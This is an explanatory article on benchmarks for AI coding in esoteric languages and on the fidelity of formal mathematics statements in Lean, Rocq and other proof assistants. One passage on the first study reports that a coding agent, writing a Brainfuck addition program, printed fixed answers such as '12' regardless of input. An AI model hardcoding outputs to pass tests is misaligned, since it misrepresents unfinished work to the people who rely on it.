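The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels, and each comes with six tests that a program must all pass. At the hardest level, for example, people in a circle are eliminated one by one and the program has to find the survivor. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the full documentation of each language and tried five ways of prompting:

- the documentation alone;
- the documentation and three worked examples;
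- up to five revisions, with the expected and actual output of every test;
- the same, with comments from a second model call that acts as a critic;
- a planner that writes the method in ordinary words, an editor that turns it into code, and a critic.

The table shows the best score in each language across all models and methods. The repository counts are from May 2026 and cover GitHub projects tagged with the language's name. Python had 684,596 such projects.

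| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer follows in any of four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols and a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters change each other's values by talking | 11 | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
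| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning | 125 | 0% |

The top models scored 100% on the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The 11.2% score amounts to nine solved problems, and in the esoteric languages no model solved a problem above the easiest level. Worked examples raised the average score by 0.8 points, which was not significant.

On its March 2026 project page, *EsoLang-Bench* drew the sweeping conclusion that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". Its abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes a similar claim about high scores on standard benchmarks. The revised version of May keeps "genuine reasoning" in its title, but its abstract more carefully describes the benchmark as measuring how well models "generalise algorithmic problem-solving to programming languages outside their training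 distribution". A model can fail at that without having memorized the Python it writes.

Some of the scores may also be credited to the wrong models. The revised version names GPT-5.4 xhigh (xhigh is a setting for very long reasoning), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. An earlier version names GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 instead, yet all 75 scores for these three models are identical in the two versions. Different models are very unlikely to get exactly the same scores, so one of the lists is almost certainly wrong.

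The zero for Whitespace is also suspicious because a model could have scored 3.8% by copying the worked examples. Sharma and Chopra write that these examples gave away no solutions, but according to their appendix, the ones for Whitespace solved three of the 80 problems. All five models still scored 0, so it seems they couldn't reliably write out a long string of invisible characters. Sharma and Chopra found that models added visible text even when told not to.

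The earlier version also tested two coding agents, models that work in a loop and can run programs. OpenAI's Codex solved 11 Brainfuck problems, or 13.8%, and failed nearly all those that required reading or printing numbers. It made ten attempts at a program to add two numbers. The first printed ";" for the input "5 7", and later ones printed fixed answers such as "12" whatever the input. Sharma and Chopra concluded that if the training data lack a pattern such as reading decimal numbers, "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it".

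### A program that writes the program

The second study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), disproved that. It tested six newer agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. After each submission, it learned only how many of the six tests had passed.

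| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The researchers ran every combination three times, and no result varied by more than two problems.

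Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. They only had to print or repeat text, and the longest had 115 characters. On the sum of two numbers, its first program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program, and this one, 24,500 characters long, passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call the technique metaprogramming. A stripped-down generator of this kind might look like this:

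```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.pos = 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell

    def move(self, a, b):   # add cell a to cell b and empty a
        self.goto(a); self.code += "["
        self.goto(b); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(a); self.code += "-]"
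```

If the pointer is at cell 1, `move(1, 0)` produces `[<+>-]`, the loop from the short program above. If it is at cell 7, `move(7, 3)` produces `[<<<<+>>>>-]`. Python tracks the pointer and counts the arrows, which matters because one mistake in either would make the rest of the program wrong.

Opus added functions to its generator for storing a number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, doing arithmetic with carrying, and handling conditions. It reused the file for later problems. To compute the least common multiple, it combined its existing multiplication and greatest-common-divisor methods. GPT-5.4 xhigh built a generator with much the same structure. The instructions described the language and the rules of the test but did not suggest this approach.

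### Banning the generator and giving it away

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write Brainfuck directly. They also tried generators in other languages:

| Brainfuck problems solved, of 80 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

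Befunge-98 scores also fell sharply without generators. Part of the drop may come from losing the command shell, which the researchers removed to enforce the ban but which an agent can also use to test its programs in bulk. But the drop is so large, and the choice of generator language matters so little, that generators must account for much of it.

The next experiment examined why weaker agents didn't do the same. In one condition, they received written advice drawn from Opus's work, such as "Treat Python as a compiler, not a scratchpad", and tips on storing numbers as digits. In the other, they also received a small library of helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

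| Problems solved, of 80 | Alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers' explanation is convincing for Brainfuck. Sonnet could use a generator but couldn't build a reliable one, and telling it to build one didn't help. The explanation fits the Befunge-98 result less well, because the only code in that library was a simulator for Befunge programs, and GPT-5.4 mini could already run its programs as often as it liked with the benchmark's own interpreter. Being able to call the simulator inside its own scripts may have helped, but the experiment doesn't show this.

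Haiku's results show that this kind of help, like practice runs, is useless to an agent that can't build on it. Opus improved steadily as Sharma and colleagues let agents run their programs more times, from three per problem to unlimited, but Haiku stayed near zero.

### What else changed between the two studies

Generators don't explain the whole reversal. Without them, GPT-5.4 xhigh still solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 5 in the first study. The agents in the second study also kept notes and files from earlier problems and received new descriptions of the languages. These descriptions contradict the first paper on at least one important point. The first paper prints a Shakespeare program with the line "You are 72." as a verified solution, but the second study's instructions give that line as an example of an error.

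The models may also have differed, given the confusion over names in the first study. If the earlier list is correct, GPT-5.2 produced the scores of 2 to 9 problems, and the reversal is partly due to a change of model. Tools alone were not enough, since Kimi K2.5 had the same tools and solved 2 to 5 problems in every language except Whitespace.

Sharma and colleagues emphasize a comparison between Kimi and Opus that may involve two different Kimi models. Kimi scores 76.8% and Opus 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real Python projects, but they are 76 points apart on the esoteric languages. If both Kimi scores came from the same model, two models with almost equal Python skills would differ enormously in how well they adapt to a new language. However, 76.8% is the published score of K2.5, and the paper's settings list "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an older model. The comparison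 between Opus and Haiku doesn't have this problem, but Haiku is also clearly weaker on some ordinary tests.

### Rare or merely awkward

Esoteric languages are both rare and awkward, so either trait could cause a low score. Sharma and Chopra argue in Appendix Q of their paper that difficulty alone does not reduce scores to single digits, since AI systems have solved Olympiad problems, found new algorithms and written good code in moderately rare languages such as Rust.

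This reply doesn't address the main objection, which is that a language without variables, in which adding two numbers takes thousands of symbols, might be hard to write however much of it a model had seen. The best models solve all the problems in Python, so their ability to handle the problems is not in doubt. Olympiad problems and Rust provide little evidence about whether the language itself is the obstacle. Sharma and Chopra concede that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause, for example one with an invented language that models see in varying amounts during training.

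How awkward a language is to program in seems to affect the agents' scores a great deal. Brainfuck has about 180 times as many GitHub repositories as Shakespeare, but five of the six agents solved more problems in Shakespeare. A likely reason is that a Shakespeare program can read a whole number with the line "Listen to your heart" and print one with "Open your heart". Befunge-98 and Whitespace also have commands for this. Only Brainfuck makes the programmer take numbers apart digit by digit, which is where Codex failed.

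Rarity also lowers scores, as the results in Gleam, an ordinary and convenient language, showed. Either property can bring scores close to zero, so a benchmark that combines them can't show how much each contributes.

Similarity to a familiar language also matters. Sharma and Chopra contrast their results with a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues (not the one on PolyMath), whose four languages they describe as derived from Python. In Pyth, one of the four, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The model could connect these examples with the Python it knew, which it could not do with Brainfuck. An agent that writes a generator makes the connection itself, because functions such as `move` let it work mostly in Python.

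### Transfer or a way round

The second study refutes the idea that strong models can't work in an unfamiliar language, but it is weaker evidence about memorization. The problems are standard exercises such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, so a model that had memorized the Python solutions and could write a generator would also score highly. A session with looser rules provides a little evidence against pure recall. The usual way to check whether one word is a rotation of another is to look for it inside the other word written twice. Opus considered this, decided that searching for text would be too hard in Brainfuck, and compared every possible rotation instead.

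Whether a generated program counts as transfer depends on the skill an evaluator wants to measure. An agent has to understand Brainfuck's loops to write `move` correctly, and human programmers also leave machine code to compilers. But once the functions work, most of what remains is Python, the language that models know best. Sonnet went from 12 to 64 with functions that other models had written, which shows how much the functions matter.

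The scores with generators, 64 and 79, measure whether an agent can produce a working program in a strange language by any means. The scores without them, 27 and 29, come closer to measuring skill in the language itself. The second measure may matter more to a company with an in-house language, because its programmers have to read and maintain the code, and a 24,500-character program for adding two numbers would be of little use to them.

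## Stating mathematics problems in a proof language

An evaluator can run a Brainfuck program on test inputs to see whether it solves the problem, but no similar test exists for a problem rewritten in a proof language. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original English, so if the translation is wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different problem. A formal statement has fidelity if it means the same as the original problem.

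### From a competition problem to a theorem

The fifth problem of the 1987 AIME asks for the value of 3x²y², where x and y are integers such that y² + 3x²y² = 517 + 30x². The answer is 588. In Lean the problem can be stated like this, with 3x²y² written as 3(xy)²:

```lean
theorem aime_1987_p5 (x y : ℤ)
    (h₀ : y ^ 2 + 3 * (x * y) ^ 2 = 517 + 30 * x ^ 2) :
    3 * (x * y) ^ 2 = 588 := by
  sorry
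```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem aime_1987_p5` | Announces a theorem and gives it a name |
| `(x y : ℤ)` | x and y are any two values of type ℤ, the integers |
| `^` and `*` | Power and multiplication |
| `(h₀ : ...)` | A hypothesis named h₀, which the proof may use |
| `:` after the last bracket | Separates the assumptions from the goal |
| `3 * (x * y) ^ 2 = 588` | The goal, which the model has to prove |
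| `:=` | The proof follows |
| `by` | The proof consists of tactics, commands that simplify the goal step by step |
| `sorry` | A placeholder for the missing proof |

The translator chooses the types and writes the hypotheses and the goal. The types matter as much as the formulas. If x and y were real numbers (ℝ), the theorem would be false, because x = 0 and y = √517 satisfy the hypothesis but make 3x²y² equal to 0. The usual solution also needs integers, because it involves rewriting the equation as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 and checking the whole-number factors of 507. Only 13 × 39 works, which gives x² = 4 and y² = 49.

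Lean would accept both the correct version and the false version with real numbers, since both are well formed. Its type-checking catches errors such as adding a number to a set, but it can't show that the statement has the intended meaning.

Most of the reasoning needed to solve a word problem may happen during translation. The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies could become `4 * 24 / 16 = 6`, which Lean proves by arithmetic, but the translator must interpret the whole problem to write that line.

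### miniF2F, by hand and by model

Zheng and colleagues wrote miniF2F's formal statements by hand. Of its 488 problems, 260 come from the MATH benchmark, 90 from the American Mathematics Competitions, 40 from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 30 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and 68 from school and undergraduate material. They focused on algebra, number theory and inequalities because most proof assistants had little existing geometry or combinatorics to build on.

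A trained person needed about 15 minutes to write each miniF2F statement and half as long to review it, which comes to about 180 hours for all 488 statements in one proof assistant. The first version was complete in Lean and in Metamath, a very simple system whose only rule is substitution, and partial in Isabelle and HOL Light. For multiple-choice questions, the team usually formalized only the right answer. They left out word problems whose main difficulty was turning the words into formulas.

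In 2025, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues (2025), in *MiniF2F in Rocq*, used language models to produce a version for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The models received each problem in English, Lean and Isabelle and had to write the Rocq statement, without a proof. After each round, the researchers checked the results against the sources and passed on only the problems that remained:

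1. Four models, from GPT-4o mini to OpenAI's o1, each had one prompt per problem. This produced 68% of the statements.
2. Two models had up to three attempts and saw their earlier failures with Rocq's error messages.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a prompt with advice on common errors, such as those with complex numbers and finite sums, and had 6 and then 24 attempts.

In the end, 478 of the 488 problems had a Rocq statement. An expert compared 50 of these with their Lean versions and found six discrepancies, but in all six the Rocq statement translated the English correctly. Comparing the two can't reveal a mistake they share, and the Lean statements contained many mistakes. Viennot and colleagues also warn that a correct Rocq statement may be harder to prove than its Lean counterpart.

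PutnamBench is a harder set, drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates between 1962 and 2023. It has 1,709 formal statements across several proof assistants. The Lean portion had 644 statements at first and 658 later. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proved 80.7% of miniF2F's test problems but only 24 of PutnamBench's original 644 Lean statements.

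### How a statement stops matching its problem

Often the goal contains the answer, as in the first section's small example. A 1997 IMO problem asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. The original miniF2F statement lists the three solutions, (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3), so the model only has to prove that there are no others. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, replaced the list with a blank:

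```lean
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 1 ≤ x ∧ 1 ≤ y) :
    x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x ↔ (x, y) ∈ imo_1997_p5_solution := by
  sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, ∧ means "and", ↔ means "exactly when" and ∈ means "belongs to". The model has to replace the first `sorry` with a set of pairs and the second with a proof. This is closer to the exam, but a model could define the set as "all pairs with x^(y²) = y^x", which would make the proof trivial. Someone therefore has to check that the answer is an explicit list.

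Natural numbers cause another kind of error. They can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that defines P = t² − 12t + 180, where t is a day from 1 to 6, and asks when P is 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version made t a natural number. On all six days t² is smaller than 12t, so t² − 12t becomes 0 and P is always 180. The theorem that P is 160 exactly when t is 2 is therefore false, and no model can prove it. Making t an integer fixes the error.

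Lean's functions must also return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib, Lean's main library, therefore fills in values where mathematicians leave a function undefined, so that 2/0 = 0 and √(−1) = 0. Its logarithm uses the absolute value of a negative input, so log(−2) equals log 2, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the logarithm of a negative number as 0.

Mathlib's values for roots of negative numbers made a miniF2F problem about cube roots unprovable. The problem assumes that the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3 and claims that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. At school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's general power function takes a complex cube root, 1 + √3·i, and keeps its real part, 1. Some negative numbers therefore also satisfy the assumption, and for them r³ + 1/r³ is negative. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement is false. Adding the hypothesis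 0 ≤ r is one way to fix it.

Dropping part of a problem can make it easier or impossible. The original miniF2F statement of a 1983 IMO problem includes the inequality to be proved but omits the question of when its two sides are equal. One problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, is to prove that the midpoints between pairs of 997 points include at least 1,991 distinct points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the theorem was false.

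A dropped condition can also make the hypotheses contradict each other. One problem in FormalMath, a large Lean collection, concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version leaves out "positive":

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
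    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

The sign ∀ means "for all", and ∣ means "divides". Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis `ha` therefore implies 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove the theorem in a line or two without any number theory. A model proved another early CombiBench statement by deriving a contradiction. That statement required that no number below N be a period of a certain sequence, but 0 is a period of every sequence.

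Sometimes it isn't clear which formal statement is more faithful to the exam problem. A 1990 AIME problem contains three fractions, and the original miniF2F version adds hypotheses that their denominators are nonzero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these hypotheses because they saw them as unearned help. But a fraction on an exam paper already implies a nonzero denominator. Without the hypotheses, the model also has to rule out cases that exist only because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

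### What the audits found

Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their Lean statements, found errors in about 40% of the formal statements, and corrected more than 300. Sixteen were unprovable. They released a simplified version (v2s), in which both the English and the Lean contain the answer, and a competition version (v2c), in which the model has to find the answer or choose among the options.

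Even carefully corrected statements can contain mistakes. For one AMC question, the English answer choices include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, but the v2c statement printed in the paper lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem is still provable because the right answer, 2, is in both lists.

ProofNet contains 371 undergraduate textbook exercises. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of its Lean 4 statements (31.8%). They released a corrected set, ProofNet#.

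Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for faults automatically, for example by looking for a subtraction that might go below zero or for numbers that disprove the theorem. They ran the programs on about 10,300 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. A problem that appears in several versions is counted each time, and 199 of the 398 proven faults are of one kind in ProverBench, whose files assume facts as axioms instead of proving them. The warnings are less reliable than the proofs. In a hand-checked sample of 55 from ProverBench, 13 were false alarms. The programs also can't detect that a translator has left out half of a question, because they don't use the English text.

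Newer models can read both the informal and the formal version of a problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematicians wrote and reviewed 50 Lean statements, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the Lean statements. For another seven, they found that the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out necessary assumptions.

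### What corrected versions do to scores

The table shows the percentage of the 244 miniF2F test problems that five provers, models trained to write formal proofs, solved in up to 32 attempts:

| Prover | Original | Corrected, answer given (v2s) | Corrected, answer to be found (v2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
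| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |

These falls are the net result of two opposite effects. Repairing unprovable statements raises scores, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 8 of the 13 repaired statements in the test set. Restoring the full difficulty of simplified problems lowers scores. The older Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 33 of the 45 most heavily simplified test problems before correction and 13 after.

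For Goedel-Prover-V2, however, the corrections explain little of the drop. It solved 19 fewer problems in v2s than in the original, but the unprovable and simplified problems account for a net loss of only 2. The remaining net loss of 17 came from other problems. Other edits may explain some of it, and the prover may also have seen the original statements, or close variants, in training.

The five provers rank in the same order in all three versions, so faulty statements seem to matter less for ranking provers than for comparing a model's Lean score with its English score. An error of 8 to 12 points could easily create or hide a gap between those two scores.

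Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect of unprovable statements separately. They corrected by hand 20 problems with proven faults, on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. They also found that correcting the weakened statements in ProofNet lowered scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can therefore have a plausible overall score even though many of its items are wrong.

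### Review by people and translation back into words

The most reliable check is for someone who knows both the mathematics and the proof language to compare the original problem with its translation. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) are formalizing the 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook, and have finished 430. One mathematician prepares each statement and another reviews it. The team describes this work as the most laborious part of the project.

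Lee and colleagues' tests of models show that type-checking guarantees little about whether a formal statement is faithful to the original exercise. OpenAI's Codex, which could retry using Lean's error messages, produced at least one well-formed statement for 95.5% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, rated only 51.2% of Codex's files as faithful and another 38.4% as partly faithful. These shares are rough because Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts.

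Back-translation works here much as it does between human languages. One model turns the Lean into English, and another compares the English with the original problem. Herald is a model that translates mathematics into Lean, and an automatic judge of this kind approved its translations for 97.5% of the miniF2F test problems. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check the translations and accepted 62.7%.

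That difference exaggerates the judge's leniency, because the two figures measure different things. Herald made 128 attempts per problem, and the judge had many chances to approve one, whereas the experts read only the first attempt that passed type-checking. Even a strict judge becomes unreliable with so many chances. If it wrongly approves 3% of bad translations, the probability that it approves at least one of 128 independent bad ones is

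> 1 − 0.97¹²⁸ = 98%

With one attempt per problem, the judge was actually stricter than the experts, approving 49.6% against their 55.3%.

### Proving each statement from the other

If a trusted formal version of a problem already exists, a program can check a new translation against it by trying to prove each statement from the other. This method is called bidirectional equivalence (BEq). For the first section's small problem, with x as an integer, the trusted statement is `2 * x + 3 = 11 → x = 4`, where the arrow means "implies", and a model has written `11 = 3 + 2 * x → x = 4`. The program can prove the second statement from the first by rearranging 11 = 3 + 2x into 2x + 3 = 11 and applying the first statement. The other direction works the same way, so the translation passes.

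The prover must not be too strong. Suppose the model instead reads the English as twice the sum and writes `2 * (x + 3) = 11 → x = 4`. No integer satisfies this equation, because the left side is even, so the statement is vacuously true, like the FormalMath theorem. The trusted statement is also true, so a strong prover can prove each statement without using the other, and the mistranslation passes. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that this works for any two theorems, such as "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". When they asked a language model only for proofs that Lean accepts, it proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs under two of four prompts.

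BEq therefore restricts the prover. BEq+, a version by Poiroux and colleagues that uses no language model, tries a fixed list of strategies in each direction:

1. It asks Lean to prove the goal directly, using the other statement.
2. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive the other statement's assumptions.
3. If that fails too, it first derives the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact and tries to finish from there.

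The restrictions don't stop every false match. Li and colleagues collected 100 non-equivalent pairs designed to be difficult, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. False matches are rare on more typical translations, where the method's main weakness is missing correct ones. BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the correct translations in Poiroux and colleagues' data. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) reports that it missed 39.3% of a group of pairs agreed to be equivalent. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), the original BEq accepted 57 of 122 correct translations of miniF2F problems but only 8 of 49 for ProofNet, probably because ProofNet's undergraduate mathematics needs longer proofs. BEq may therefore score lower on a harder benchmark because its proof search fails more often, even if the translations are just as good.

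A failed check shows only that the permitted search found no proof. A proof may need a library theorem that the program didn't try or a step that its rules exclude. Proving that two statements are not logically equivalent requires disproving one of the implications between them, which is impossible if both statements are true, because a true statement follows from anything. For example, "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" mean different things, but no proof in Lean can show that they aren't equivalent.

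To check whether two statements are equivalent, Li and colleagues let any prover look for a proof, but accept it only if it turns one statement into the other by a few kinds of step, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. With proofs written by a language model, this method recognized 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and accepted none of 104 non-equivalent ones. It missed the other 77 equivalent pairs, so a rejection is inconclusive.

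*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) already uses the method to score machine translations of the miniF2F test problems. The score depends on both the prover and the quality of the trusted statements. If a trusted statement contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes and a faithful one may fail. Before Poiroux and colleagues corrected ProofNet, nearly a third of its statements could have caused such scoring errors.

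## Moving theorems and proofs from one proof assistant to another

Many AI provers write only Lean, while a large share of older formal proofs exists only in Rocq, Isabelle or HOL Light. A model that does well in Lean may have learned how to prove theorems, or it may have learned only Lean's commands and library names. To find out, researchers ask models to translate a theorem from one proof assistant to another, and the target assistant checks the result.

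### One attempt in twelve directions

Wu and colleagues built ITPEval, the broadest test of translating between proof assistants. Each of its 390 items exists in Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, which gives 12 directions of translation.

| Source | Items | Content of each file |
|---|---|---|
| Babel-formal | 16 | 2 to 19 lemmas on subjects such as groups and topology, with all the definitions they need |
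| Formalizing 100 Theorems | 58 | A classical theorem, such as the irrationality of √2, taken from a real project that uses a library; 21 lemmas on average |
| miniF2F | 316 | The statement of one competition problem |

In the statement task, the proofs in the source file are placeholders. In the proof task, the model has to translate the proofs too, which leaves out miniF2F. Each model had one attempt per file and saw no error messages, and the target assistant had to accept the whole file. The table shows the percentage of accepted files:

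| Model | Statements | Proofs | Proofs in self-contained files | Proofs in library files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.1 | 10.5 | 29.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

Many failures look like slips rather than missing knowledge. In 69 cases a model translated a file with its proofs but failed on the same file without them, which should be easier. The five models also failed on largely different files. Models translated the statements of harder problems about as often as those of easier ones, succeeding on 16.5% of AIME problems and 15.1% of the easier AMC problems.

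### The target matters more than the source

The next table shows the percentage of accepted statements in each direction, averaged over the five models:

| From | To Lean | To Rocq | To Isabelle | To HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | – | 15.2 | 17.6 | 23.0 |
| Rocq | 9.4 | – | 19.9 | 23.1 |
| Isabelle | 4.3 | 19.0 | – | 21.9 |
| HOL Light | 6.6 | 15.4 | 25.8 | – |

Models translated four times as many statements from Lean to Isabelle as from Isabelle to Lean. HOL Light accepted 22% to 23% of the statements translated into it, regardless of which proof assistant they came from.

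These averages combine very different results across models. GPT-5.5 had 1,360 accepted statements, 946 of them in HOL Light, where it succeeded 80.9% of the time. In the other three languages it succeeded 11.8% of the time, against about 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so GPT-5.5's overall lead comes entirely from HOL Light.

Wu and colleagues suggest that Isabelle's structured style helps models write well-formed statements. Another likely reason is that Isabelle and HOL Light are more lenient about names. If a statement uses a function that doesn't exist, such as `squareroot` where the library has `sqrt`, both systems treat the unknown name as a variable and accept the statement, which is then about an arbitrary function instead of the square root. Lean and Rocq normally reject such a statement.

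This leniency rarely helps with proofs, because a fact about square roots is rarely true of every function. Isabelle was the second-easiest target for statements but the hardest for proofs, with 1.9% to 3.2% accepted. HOL Light was the easiest target for both, so leniency can't be the whole explanation.

The low scores in Lean probably don't measure knowledge of Lean either. GPT-5.5 successfully translated only 29 of 948 miniF2F statements into Lean. In a separate experiment, it had to write Lean statements for 100 problems stated in English. Lean accepted 2 when the prompt asked only for Lean, and 16 when it asked for all four languages at once. This increase suggests that the model was making small errors of form, which it could often fix after seeing an error message, as models did when Viennot and colleagues had them translate miniF2F into Rocq.

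### How many accepted statements were right

Wu and colleagues then ran a two-way proof check (BEq) on the 322 miniF2F statements that Lean had accepted, and 174 (54.0%) passed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62 of 74 passed. GPT-5.5 had the most accepted statements overall but the lowest pass rate in Lean, at 10 of 29.

The true share of faithful translations is probably higher. The program could not extract the statement from 26 of the 322 files and counted them all as failures. It also missed some equivalent pairs. Wu and colleagues print three failures as examples and class two as equivalent. They call the third a real weakening, but its two equations are also equivalent. The reference uses x − y = 14,238 for integers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version uses the same equation for natural numbers, whose subtraction stops at 0. Because 14,238 isn't 0, x must be larger than y, and the subtraction gives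 the same result in both.

### Libraries and logic

Lean and Rocq share a logical foundation in which a type can depend on a value, so "lists of exactly n numbers" is a type. Isabelle and HOL Light use higher-order logic, whose types are simpler. Translation was not much easier within these pairs than between them, which suggests that logic is not the main obstacle. Statement translation succeeded 18.1% of the time within a pair and 16.1% between pairs. Proof translation succeeded less often within a pair (3.2%) than between pairs (4.1%), and the two directions between Lean and Rocq averaged only 2.2%.

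Wu and colleagues conclude that libraries are the largest obstacle, because GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of the proofs in self-contained files and 5.2% in library files. The files also differ in length, though. The self-contained files average about 10 lemmas. A model with a 95% chance of getting each lemma right would complete a file of that length 60% of the time and a file of 21 lemmas 34% of the time, even if neither used a library. For the most complex of the self-contained files, the HOL Light version also states the lemmas as axioms, so a model translating from it has no proofs to follow.

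Better evidence comes from translation by fixed rules, without a language model. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) describes a chain of programs that turns HOL Light proofs into Rocq proofs, although the two systems have different foundations. At first, the translated theorems are about HOL Light's own real numbers, not the ones Rocq users work with. People therefore had to write about 8,000 lines of Rocq to prove that the two libraries' definitions match. After that, theorems about real numbers could be transferred automatically.

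### The same theorem in a program verifier

The difficulty of a theorem also depends on how much of the proof the target system automates. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche et al., 2025) translates miniF2F into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes what a function requires and ensures. Dafny combines these conditions with the code into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, an automatic solver. If Z3 fails, the programmer adds hints, such as intermediate claims, instead of writing a full step-by-step proof.

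Dafny was made for checking software and lacked much of the mathematics in miniF2F. Bakšys and colleagues had to add 81 definitions, including complex numbers, logarithms and sums over sets, before they could state all the problems. They also wrote 174 lemmas for standard facts, such as the rule for changing the base of a logarithm. The additions come to about 1,200 lines, compared with more than two million in Lean's Mathlib.

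The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can't be simplified. In Dafny, with a shorter name, it is:

```dafny
lemma irreducible(n: nat)
  requires n > 0
  ensures gcd(21*n + 4, 14*n + 3) == 1
{}
```

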